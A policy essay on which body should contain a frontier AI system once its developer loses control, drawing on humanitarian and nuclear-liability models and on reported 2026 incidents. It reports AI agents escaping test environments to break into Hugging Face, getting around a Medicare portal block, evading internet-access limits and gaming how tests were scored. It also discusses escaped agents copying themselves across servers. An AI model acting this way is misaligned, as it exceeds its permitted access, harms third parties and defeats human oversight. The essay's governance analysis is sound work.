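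European governments have a duty to act when they know of an immediate threat to life. But no law yet seems to name the body responsible for containing a frontier AI system after its developer has failed.

| Part | European Commission | Offices in the three US states | Companies, under the accord and their frameworks | Governments, under general law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of responsibility | Power to intervene | Duty to receive reports, with some powers to enforce | Legal duties to report and reduce risk; voluntary promises on top | Duty to protect life in Europe; mainly powers in the US |
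| Named holder | Yes, but of a power | Yes, for handling reports | Yes, for each company's own models | The state as a whole |
| Defined scope | Models with systemic risk; disputed during testing | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Set largely by each company | Threats to life within the state's jurisdiction |
| Trigger | When the Commission finds a measure "necessary and appropriate" | None for containing a system | The company's own danger levels | In Europe, a real and immediate risk that officials know or should know about |
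| Capability | 36 people in the evaluation unit | Disaster managers in two states, without a containment role | Best knowledge of the models | Police and cyber-security agencies, with no assigned role |
| Money | No fund for containment | No fund for containment | The company's own | General public budgets |
| Access | Through the provider | Through developers' reports and, in Illinois, audits | Direct, until the company loses control | Through orders to companies on the state's own territory |
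| Answerability | Weak, because it may lawfully decline to act | Weak for the office; penalties fall on developers | The board, plus penalties in some states | Courts in Europe, often years later; mostly voters in the US |

AI companies know their systems best, but the duty of last resort matters most when those companies have failed. At that point governments have the widest reach, though only within their own borders. In the example, Irish officials could have the servers in Ireland switched off, but the copies in Ohio would keep running. The power companies would then depend on someone in Ohio or Washington deciding to act.

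## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about who acts

The escaped agent in Ireland and Ohio was invented, but in 2026 real AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. Although the known harm was small each time, these incidents are the best evidence so far of who notices, who acts and who explains when a developer's first safeguards fail.

### Hugging Face: the victim acted first

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The tests were supposed to stay inside a closed environment. Agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's August technical report. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack.

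Hugging Face found the intruder within days. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, staff closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They also brought in outside forensic specialists and told law enforcement, but they did not know whose agents had broken in.

Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then used an open-weight model on the company's own computers. A smaller victim might not have had the equipment or the people to do this.

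OpenAI had received several warnings by then. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. They took it offline and tightened the restrictions, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp how significant the agents' messages were. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as warnings the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

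On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, after another internal alert, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. The two companies compared findings the next day and realised they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

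Each company could contain only part of the problem. Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own machines but could not switch them off. On 19 July, agents were attacking OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with that family of models, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. OpenAI needed nine days to find everything that was running, even on its own systems.

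OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine the agents' behaviour, and their work is a partial check on the company's account. OpenAI described the agents as cheating by looking for the solutions to their tasks. METR thought the attack had more to do with finding out how the test was scored than with stealing answers. This difference has little bearing on who was responsible, but it suggests that the reviewers did not simply repeat OpenAI's account.

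### The Medicare portal: 84 days without notice

Another OpenAI agent had already broken into an Australian government website on 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), but nobody had noticed. The agent's task was to research public spending on medicine. When a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way around the block, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records.

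OpenAI discovered the break-in only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to search its records of old tests and training runs. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 55 days after it happened. The company then waited 29 days before telling anyone in Australia.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had delayed giving notice because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he attributed the way OpenAI gave notice to staff treating the breach as a technical matter and looking for technical counterparts. Checking facts can justify some delay, but it doesn't explain why the company could not send a short warning while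 it checked.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November at a senator's request. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address where the public can report security problems. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 89 days after the break-in.

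The warning then moved slowly through the government. The offices of the prime minister and several other ministers heard about it on 19 September, as did the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute, which the government had launched earlier that year. That day, a ministerial adviser asked whether Services Australia had involved the institute, and the agency's head of cybersecurity replied that it had not. He had reasonably been concentrating on verifying and fixing the problem, but apparently nobody else had the job of telling the institute.

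The nine days did no known harm here because the agent had left long before, but they could matter a great deal if an agent were still active. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said the usual time between the discovery of a weakness and an attack on it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

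Government staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. The head of cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed the breach on 24 September, 98 days after it happened. OpenAI took 84 days to tell the government, which took another 14 to tell the public.

#### What the inquiry learned

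Parliament had set up a committee on AI in August, before anyone in Australia knew about the breach. At its hearing on 6 October, Kwon apologised and agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. By then, OpenAI had confirmed that agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, though some of it was public. It had also told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that notification was currently at their discretion.

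On 12 October, the committee advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The committee's final report contains 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes evaluators with "employee-like access" to a company's systems. Such evaluators might have questioned the decision to restart OpenAI's tests on 7 July, and might have seen the Medicare incident in August, when only OpenAI knew about it.

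The government ran a separate review and on 10 November accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including a proposal to consider mandatory incident reporting. It kept the findings secret, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), so outsiders cannot check what the review concluded about the government's own nine days. The obligations that ministers are considering, which include security controls, independent evaluation and rapid notice, would fall on AI companies.

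### Who acted in each case

| Question | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Who detected it? | Hugging Face found the intrusion; OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July | OpenAI, by 12 August, in a search of old records |
| Who contained it? | Hugging Face on its own machines; OpenAI where the agents were running | Nobody at the time; Services Australia took the portal offline on 15 September |
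| When did the affected party know? | Within days, but it learned who was responsible only on 20 July | OpenAI emailed on 10 September; staff saw the email on 11 September |
| When did the government know? | Law enforcement by 16 July, without the attacker's identity | The agency on 11 September; the prime minister's office on 19 September |
| Who bore the cost? | Each company did its own repairs and investigation | The government for its checks and repairs; OpenAI for its own review |
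| Who explained it publicly? | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July and in August | The prime minister on 24 September; OpenAI in the following days |

In both cases the affected organisation had to clean up its own systems after somebody else's agent. None of these accounts mentions OpenAI paying for that work, though it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its own search by early October. According to HeadTopics, Australian police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Hugging Face, by contrast, had gone to law enforcement before it knew who the attacker was.

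OpenAI gave notice late in both incidents, but for different reasons. It did not know before 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, although it had enough warnings to have looked sooner. It knew about the Medicare portal from 12 August but chose to keep checking before giving notice. A reporting deadline addresses the second delay but does little about the first, because a company cannot report a breach it has not found.

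### When another firm runs the test

OpenAI itself ran the tests in the Hugging Face case, so there was little doubt which company had to stop them. Responsibility is less clear when a developer and an outside contractor share the work. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches during outside testing.

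A developer knows its model best, but a contractor may control the environment in which the model runs. If each relies on the other to watch for an escape, nobody may be watching. Like agencies that lead a cluster together, the two firms could divide the work in advance, with a contract that names who monitors the agents, who can stop the test and who warns an affected organisation. That contract would bind only the two firms, so the organisation whose systems the agent entered might still not know which of them to call.

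### Did existing responsibility work?

There is a good case that OpenAI did. It reported the Medicare breach when nobody outside the company had noticed it, and its reputation suffered considerably. It also searched billions of old test and training runs, published a long account of its failures in the Hugging Face case and supported a legal duty to report. By October it was reporting incidents faster. After another agent broke into a New South Wales government system, OpenAI told the state government within 48 hours, according to KBC. The company credited new monitoring that raises an alarm during training.

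Developers also stopped work that was valuable to them. OpenAI halted all training and use of the model that had driven the Hugging Face attack on 25 July. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

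In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to a training run on 20 September in which an agent got around limits on internet access. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Reuters reported that OpenAI then shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

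These pauses are evidence of responsibility, since each delayed work that a competitor could continue. But OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when to start again, and it had already misjudged this once, when it restarted its tests on 7 July, two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. The Hugging Face attack began within the week. The incident on 20 September also came after the summer's pauses and new safeguards. OpenAI caught it and stopped the run, so the improvements were not necessarily useless, but the incident shows that a developer can act in good faith and still lose control again.

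A sceptic could add that OpenAI had strong reasons to cooperate by September, because Hugging Face had already made the July attack public and governments in several countries were asking OpenAI questions. Its later openness may therefore be weak evidence of how a developer would behave if nobody were watching. The Medicare email counts somewhat against this suspicion, because OpenAI could probably have kept that breach secret.

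### The limits of the evidence

None of these incidents was a catastrophe. The Australian government called the Medicare breach minor, and the Hugging Face intruders reached a limited amount of internal data. Neither came near the American states' threshold for catastrophic risk. A company that apologises for reading statistics might behave differently if it faced claims for hundreds of deaths, and governments might respond faster if hospitals were losing power.

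Much of the record comes from OpenAI, whose agents caused the harm. It supplied the timeline of its own missed warnings and the first description of what its agent did in the Medicare portal. Services Australia checked its logs for further activity by the agent, but the government has not published the findings. METR and Redwood Research gave a more independent account of the July attack, though they depended on OpenAI for access.

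The known cases also cannot show how often agents break into other systems, because they include only those that somebody found and chose to disclose. A developer that doesn't search its records will have fewer to report. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government website. That is reassuring about Anthropic, but it gives no information about developers that haven't searched their records.

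The biggest limit of these incidents as evidence about a last-resort duty is that the developer could still act in each one. OpenAI could end its tests because it controlled the machines they ran on. If the agents had copied themselves to rented servers abroad, ending the tests would not have stopped them, and nothing that happened in 2026 shows who would have stepped in.

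## Where the comparison between relief and AI risk holds and where it fails

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the cluster approach with the governance of AI risk, so the one made here has not yet faced published criticism. In the nearest work, *The governance gap in humanitarian AI*, McElhinney, Mazumder and Tjalve discuss a different problem, the oversight of AI tools that help aid organisations decide who receives help. They argue that individual agencies' policies cannot close the gaps in that oversight.

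The duty to act as provider of last resort works best when needs go unmet because nobody is responsible for meeting them. The comparison is therefore useful if AI incidents go unhandled for the same reason, but much less so if they go unhandled because nobody can stop them.

### The case for naming one body

Many bodies already have some responsibility for catastrophic AI risk. California's SB 53, the EU's code of practice and companies' own policies now mention loss of control, as Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues note in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

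The gaps between such bodies are easy to predict. In the example of the hypothetical agent loose on rented servers in Ireland and Ohio, the developer knows how the agent behaves but has no access to the servers. The hosting companies can switch the servers off but don't know which customers are running copies. The power companies can see that somebody has broken in, but not who. Even if everyone did their own part well, some copies would still be running.

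Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) at RAND, a US research organisation, found much the same problem in real preparations. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, they concluded that governments and others had no common framework for analysing loss of control and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. An online essay, *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, raises the question of who decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency.

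Camp management had a similar gap before 2005, and the IASC filled it on paper by naming an agency. Coordinating relief has cost roughly 1% of aid. For AI, a government could start with a small office that has a duty officer, a list of contacts at developers and hosting companies, and responsibility for finding someone to act.

People who disagree about AI risk could both accept such an office. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction. If the sceptics are right, the office would cost little. It might also be useful in events well short of a catastrophe, since Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects that damaging AI incidents may become persistent. Waiting for volunteers is less promising because everyone benefits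 when society can withstand AI failures, and Bengio and colleagues point out that each organisation therefore has too little reason to pay for that resilience.

The low cost is also a reason for suspicion. Most cluster leads appealed to donors instead of filling gaps themselves, and an office that can only contact others cannot shut down a server. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports limited optimism among 24 US specialists who judged 11 categories of legal and policy measures. Doubts about these measures make a backstop more valuable, but a last-resort duty would itself be a legal measure and might also disappoint. The specialists answered in early 2025, before the new state laws and the incidents of 2026.

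### Acting before anyone is hurt

A cluster lead responds to people who already lack water, but after an AI catastrophe there may be nothing useful left to do. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. A residual duty makes sense for the costly kind, because somebody has to organise the effort and pay for it. For the impossible kind, a body that waited for a gap to appear would act too late, and Gruetzemacher recommends investing in resilience immediately to restrict what an AI system could attack.

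Some emergency rules already apply before an outbreak or accident has done much harm, however. Under WHO's International Health Regulations, a government must report any occurrence of smallpox or SARS, however few people are ill. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, take this as a precedent for AI. They would escalate an incident before any harm if three conditions hold:

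- there is little time to intervene
- severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts
- no single organisation can see both the source of the risk and the harm

The escaped agent probably meets all three. Its developer knows it has left but cannot see what it is doing to a power company in another country.

Gomez and colleagues found that under both the EU's AI Act and SB 53, a company usually has to report an incident only after it causes harm. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's files counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The only exception they found in SB 53 is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, which a company must report even without confirmed harm.

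The researchers designed an alternative in which loss of control by the developer, theft of a model's files or help with weapons of mass destruction triggers escalation at once. They then tried it on ten documented incidents. Five qualified for international coordination, two for a lesser alert and three for neither. An autonomous agent that pursued the wrong aims qualified only for an alert, and an alleged plot to use the poison ricin qualified for neither. These decisions may have been correct, but they show that early triggers still leave much to judgment. The researchers chose both the test and the incidents.

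Responders may have more time than the word "catastrophe" suggests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that loss of control will most likely emerge gradually, which would make it more like a drought than an earthquake. The Hugging Face attack is mixed evidence for this view. OpenAI had weeks of warnings, but the break-in came only days after it restarted its tests.

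A named body could use any quiet period to prepare, as cluster leads do when they build up stocks and train staff. It could also rehearse for a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (2025) describes an exercise that Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran four times, in which participants played senior US officials and recommended a response to an AI crisis.

Acting early on AI risk can do harm that early relief rarely does. Delivering water that nobody needs wastes money, but wrongly shutting down an AI system that hospitals use could hurt patients. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that don't work and waiting for proof may leave society exposed. A duty to act on AI risk could reasonably begin before harm occurs, but only for a short list of dangerous events.

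### Water tankers and shutdown orders

UNICEF can end a water shortage by paying for tankers, but a public office needs legal authority, not just money, to inspect a developer's computers or make a hosting company turn off a customer's servers. The IASC could not give a cluster lead that authority.

Some gaps in the response to AI harm resemble a water shortage in a relief operation. A small hospital that an AI agent had broken into might lack the forensic specialists that Hugging Face could bring in. Bengio and colleagues list offline backups for rebuilding damaged computers, and stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics, among the measures that help a society recover. A last-resort body could buy supplies or lend specialists without any new power, so the humanitarian duty needs little change to cover help for victims.

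Containing the agent is harder. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes that countries agree on rapid joint procedures to suspend risky experiments, halt model deployments and freeze financial flows. Its precedent is the emergency committee under WHO's health regulations, but WHO's recommendations do not bind governments, so the precedent is much weaker than the proposal.

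A cluster lead does not need to own tankers, and an AI body of last resort would not need to hold every power if it could get a quick decision from whoever has the authority. The European Commission can already request that a developer withdraw a model, and police can often obtain orders against a hosting company. But UNICEF can hire another water company if one refuses, whereas the AI body would have no second regulator to turn to. Legislators would have to oblige the authorities to decide, or give the body a power of its own.

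Even full authority might not be enough to contain an escaped AI system. Somani and colleagues warn that firewalls and malware detection may not stop it, and that containment may fail if the system has gained control over significant resources before anyone notices. They conclude that containment requires advances in technical research. A provider of last resort for water can send tankers, but someone may still have to invent the equivalent for an AI agent that is copying itself across rented servers.

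### When the cause is known

Relief agencies respond to earthquakes they did not cause, whereas AI developers build the systems that might escape and earn money from them. It therefore seems unfair to make taxpayers or a UN agency responsible for what a developer has left undone.

Relief agencies often fill gaps left by those who caused the suffering, as WHO did for the armies in Mosul. An agency's duty to fill the gap does not cancel the duty of those who caused the suffering. The weakness of the cluster approach as a model is that it gives WHO no way to bill an army for the surgery.

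Nuclear law has a better way of paying for accidents. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes three layers of cover under the Paris Convention: at least €700 million from private insurance, at least €500 million from national insurance and at least €300 million from states jointly. At those minimum amounts, an accident costing €1 billion would take €700 million from the private layer and €300 million from the national one. The operator's private insurance pays first, but victims do not depend on it alone.

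These layers settle who pays after an accident, but not who must cool the reactor. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) accepts the critics' point that nuclear weapons have central control and physical constraints that AI lacks, but replies that its model is civilian nuclear power. This answers only part of the criticism, because a power station is also fixed in place, while an AI agent can be in two countries at once.

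The "operator" of an AI system is also harder to identify. Bengio and colleagues note that responsibility is spread across the companies that develop a model, build applications on it and deploy them, as well as the users. If a user alters an open-weight model and it escapes from another company's application, the developer, the user and that company can each argue that somebody else should have acted first, and a court may need years to decide. This is a reason to name a body that acts immediately and recovers its costs later. The developers' part in creating the risk therefore mainly affects who should pay, and has less effect on whether anyone should be on call.

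### Who controls access

To reach a camp, UNICEF needs permission from the affected state or from the armed group that controls the road. A body that wanted to stop an AI agent would need the cooperation of the agent's developer, the companies hosting it and the governments of the countries where those companies are based. The country suffering the harm might control none of them.

This changes governments' incentives. A government that keeps relief workers out of a flooded province leaves its own people without help, which usually gives it some reason to relent. When the threat is to a foreign power grid, a government has less reason to act quickly, and it may want to protect a company that matters to its own economy. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) observes that national AI safety institutes depend on political backing and the industry's cooperation, and that sovereignty and unequal power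 limit coordination between countries.

Access to AI developers is easier to arrange in advance than humanitarian access. UNICEF cannot know which armed group will control a road next year, but the main AI developers are few and easy to find. The United States produced 64.5% of notable AI models in 2024 and China produced 24.2%, according to Bengio and colleagues. Agreements with these two governments and their companies would therefore cover the development of almost 89% of such models. This concentration also makes a refusal more serious, because there may be no other way to get access. The figures count where organisations developed the models, not where copies run, so countries with many data centres matter too.

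Chatham House, a British research institute, argues that international organisations could activate crisis procedures without waiting for states to negotiate a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI, and the UN's digital office could write procedures for incidents that cross borders. Such procedures could settle who contacts whom, which would have helped Australian officials after the Medicare breach, but they would not give responders access to a server room.

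Lawmakers should be careful about copying the humanitarian access condition. It excuses UNICEF when an armed group blocks the road, which is fair. But if a public body's duty on AI risk contained the same excuse, a developer could suspend that duty just by refusing the body access.

### Would a backstop make developers less careful?

Moral hazard means that people take fewer precautions when somebody else will bear part of the loss. Suppose, using invented figures, that a safeguard costs a developer $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance that an AI system escapes from 5% to 2%. An escape would cost $1 billion in damage and clean-up. The safeguard prevents an expected loss of $30 million a year (3% of $1 billion), so a developer that had to pay the whole $1 billion would buy it. If a public body would pay half, the safeguard would save the developer only $15 million a year, less than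 it costs, and the developer would probably go without it.

ICVA raised the same worry about UNHCR in 2005. The most direct treatment for AI is Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which uses the term "charity hazard" for carelessness that comes from expecting the state's help. Trout counts emergency containment by the government among the costs that a company could pass on to the public, and a last-resort body would provide that containment. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which would benefit if developers bought more insurance, but the company did not fund the research.

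Trout also gives the best reply, which is that the state is already the insurer of last resort, because no government can credibly promise to leave disaster victims without relief or let a critical industry collapse. If so, developers can already expect some rescue, and leaving the post of last-resort provider empty does not remove that expectation. It only means that the state gets nothing for its guarantee. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that a government that commits in advance can demand something in return.

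It could demand a fee that depends on risk. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposed a compulsory government programme in which developers of large models would pay for each training run. Regular surveys of independent experts and developers would supply the risk estimates. Respondents would also predict one another's answers, and would earn more for answers that proved more common than predicted. In theory, this makes honesty the most profitable choice as long as most others are honest. Since developers have a reason to understate their own risk, the programme could ignore a developer's estimate when setting that developer's fee.

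In the example, a fee equal to the state's expected loss would be $25 million without the safeguard (5% of $500 million) and $10 million with it. The safeguard would then save the developer $15 million in fees and $15 million in its own expected losses. This $30 million saving exceeds the safeguard's $20 million cost, so the developer would again choose to buy it. A flat fee would not have this effect, because the developer would pay the same amount with or without the safeguard.

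Governments have rarely managed to price risk like this. The US programme for nuclear plants based its fees on a plant's maximum power output, which gave operators no reason to run an existing plant more safely. The US programme that backs terrorism insurers charges roughly flat rates, and only after an attack. Trout cites evidence, from a comparison with similar programmes abroad, that it created moral hazard among insurers. The survey method is largely untested for this purpose, and Trout's 2024 paper calls for more trials.

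The nuclear programme did better at making the industry pay before the state. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, insurers cover about the first $500 million of an accident and the nuclear companies together cover about the next $13 billion, with the government behind them. The government later phased out its promise to indemnify operators, partly because of charity hazard, and relied more on the industry's pooled cover. But sharing liability did not quickly make the companies supervise one another. They had been liable for each other's accidents since 1975, and Trout notes that they set up an effective self-regulatory body only after the Three Mile Island accident, when they also began paying premiums in advance.

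A government can also charge a company for emergency help after the disaster. The companies involved in the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill relied on public emergency services, but Trout, after what the article calls a cursory look, thought the final subsidy was quite limited. Charging afterwards works only if the company can pay. Trout puts the limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion, and an AI catastrophe could cost far more and bankrupt the developer. Fees paid in advance would still encourage care in such cases, but nobody, including the government, could compensate the victims of an extinction.

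The size of this moral hazard is uncertain, because developers may expect a disaster to bring a harsh political reaction rather than a rescue, which would give them good reason to stay careful. Moral hazard is a sound argument for charging developers, but it does little to support having no provider of last resort.

### Which parts of the duty carry over

| Part of the humanitarian duty | Fit with frontier AI | Reason |
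|---|---|---|
| One named body | Carries over | Both fields have many organisations with partial mandates |
| Others get the chance to act first | Carries over, with a short deadline | Developers know their systems best, but an agent can spread quickly |
| Freedom to pay others to do the work | Carries over for help to victims | Specialists and supplies are for sale; legal authority is not |
| Duty to explain a failure | Carries over | The public cannot see inside a developer or a security agency |
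| Duty begins once people have an unmet need | Needs changing | Some harm may be irreversible |
| Lack of access excuses the lead | Needs changing | The company that caused the problem may control access |
| Lack of funds excuses the lead | Needs changing | Governments can charge developers in advance |
| The gap must appear in a response plan | Does not fit | A plan cannot list an escape that nobody foresaw |
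| Persuasion is enough when partners refuse | Does not fit containment | An appeal does not stop a running system |

The third enabling condition, security, matters less for AI because officials can usually reach a data centre safely. It could still matter if the servers were in a war zone or a hostile state.

AI's clearest advantage over relief is in funding. Lead agencies depend on donors who can refuse, whereas a provider of last resort for AI could charge the industry. Bengio and colleagues put private investment in generative AI in 2024 at $33.9 billion. A levy of 0.1% on that sum would have raised about $34 million, close to the $38.6 million that the IASC sought in its first global appeal for the clusters. The levy would pay for an office, its specialists and some contracts with hosting companies, but repairing a damaged power grid would cost far more.

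## How a last-resort duty for frontier AI could be written

The draft duty below is only an illustration. No government has proposed it, and a real agreement would need much more detail.

Governments have addressed related questions but have not created such a duty. On 9 November 2026, the leaders of nine countries, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) with nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. In it, the developers promised mechanisms to shut down models "within their control", and the signatories saw value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought the text was too weak. A last-resort duty would apply once a system has left its developer's control, a situation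 the developers' promise does not cover.

### The order of responsibility

The developer comes first, because it knows the system best and created the risk. Its home state, where it has its headquarters, comes second, because that government can order the company to cooperate and punish it for refusing. An international body, which the draft calls the Response Office, comes last. It could be a new organisation or part of an existing one.

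Host states, the countries where the agents' servers are located, are not part of this order because an agent could be running in a dozen countries whose governments have never heard of it. They must still respond quickly when asked to act.

This order follows European nuclear liability, in which the operator pays first, then its state, then all the member states. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear liability protocols ratified to strengthen compensation rights* describes the state as "insurer of last resort" for damage beyond the operator's limit. The draft extends this order from paying for damage to stopping it.

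### Three strengths of duty

A last-resort duty could be written in three ways, from weakest to strongest: as a duty to convene and warn, to arrange a response, or to act directly.

| Strength | What the Office must do | Legal authority it needs | Consent it needs from states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convene and warn | Alert governments and companies and bring them together | A right to receive reports and pass them on | Agreement to take part |
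| Arrange a response | Find somebody who can act, ask them to, and pay if necessary | A budget, power to sign contracts, and national laws that let authorities act on its requests | A promise to answer quickly, then consent to each shutdown |
| Act directly | Order hosting companies to shut down servers, or send its own team | Power under each country's law to inspect, enter and give orders | Consent in advance that still binds a government when it objects |

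The Red Cross federation accepted something like the weakest duty when it agreed to convene the shelter cluster. Australia did not know about the Medicare breach for 84 days, so a warning would have helped, but a warning alone does not switch off a server.

Direct action would be fastest, but few governments would let foreign officials shut down computers that their own hospitals or armies might use. Direct action by a national government can also go wrong. In June 2026, a US directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

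The draft therefore requires the Office to warn everyone at once and then arrange a response. Only states act directly, each on its own territory. Like a cluster lead's duty, the Office's duty is of intermediate strength.

### The draft clauses

#### Holder

> The developer must contain its system. If the developer fails, its home state must do so. If the home state fails, the Response Office must arrange containment. Each remains responsible after the next has stepped in. If nobody can identify the developer within two hours, the Office must begin arranging containment at once.

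This clause names one holder for each stage, which avoids the uncertainty of shared cluster leads. It also does not release anyone from their duties when the next holder steps in, which addresses ICVA's worry about reliance on UNHCR.

A developer could move its headquarters to a country with a weak government, much as shipowners register ships in countries with lenient rules. The home state would then achieve little in its stage. But the developer would gain less than it might expect, because the Office would take over within hours and the developer would still have to repay the costs.

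#### Scope

This duty covers a frontier AI system that its operator cannot control, or that somebody is using to attack essential services or make a weapon of mass destruction. It applies if the system could plausibly kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The duty includes containment and technical help for victims, but not compensation.

The draft borrows its figures from the three American state laws, since the IASC never defined a "critical" gap.

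The draft covers less than the EU's code of practice, which names four kinds of catastrophic risk. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) lists them as attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control, sophisticated cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people's behaviour. The draft leaves out manipulation because a government could use an emergency power against "manipulation" to silence its critics.

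Nobody can know in the first hour whether an escaped agent will cause $1 billion in damage. The word "plausibly" allows the Office to act on a reasonable estimate, but a cautious official could still wait too long. The threshold therefore applies only to arranging a response. The Office may send a warning about a smaller incident, since a false warning does much less harm than a false shutdown. Under this wording, the Medicare breach would have led only to a warning.

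#### Trigger

> The Office must warn every member state as soon as it receives a credible report, from anyone, that an AI system is defeating the limits its operator set. The developer then has two hours to contain the system, and the developer's home state has two more. The Office must arrange a response when this time runs out, or sooner if neither can contain the system. These duties apply even if no existing plan mentions the incident.

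Unlike the humanitarian duty, the draft duty has a deadline and does not depend on a response plan. It also lets the victim trigger the start of the deadline period, because a developer may be slow to notice an incident or disclose it. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to police in Philadelphia, which nobody detected for 72 days. His company sells protection against such incidents, but the delays he lists come from the developers' own disclosures.

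*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. The draft adapts this definition, which the agencies wrote for developers as part of ten voluntary practices. Those practices include shutting down unwanted activity and notifying the government.

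The draft leaves out the word "uninstructed". As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains, the agencies treat an agent as instructed if an attacker has hijacked it with hidden commands. That distinction may help an engineer find the cause, but a power company needs the same help whether the agent acted on its own or on someone's orders.

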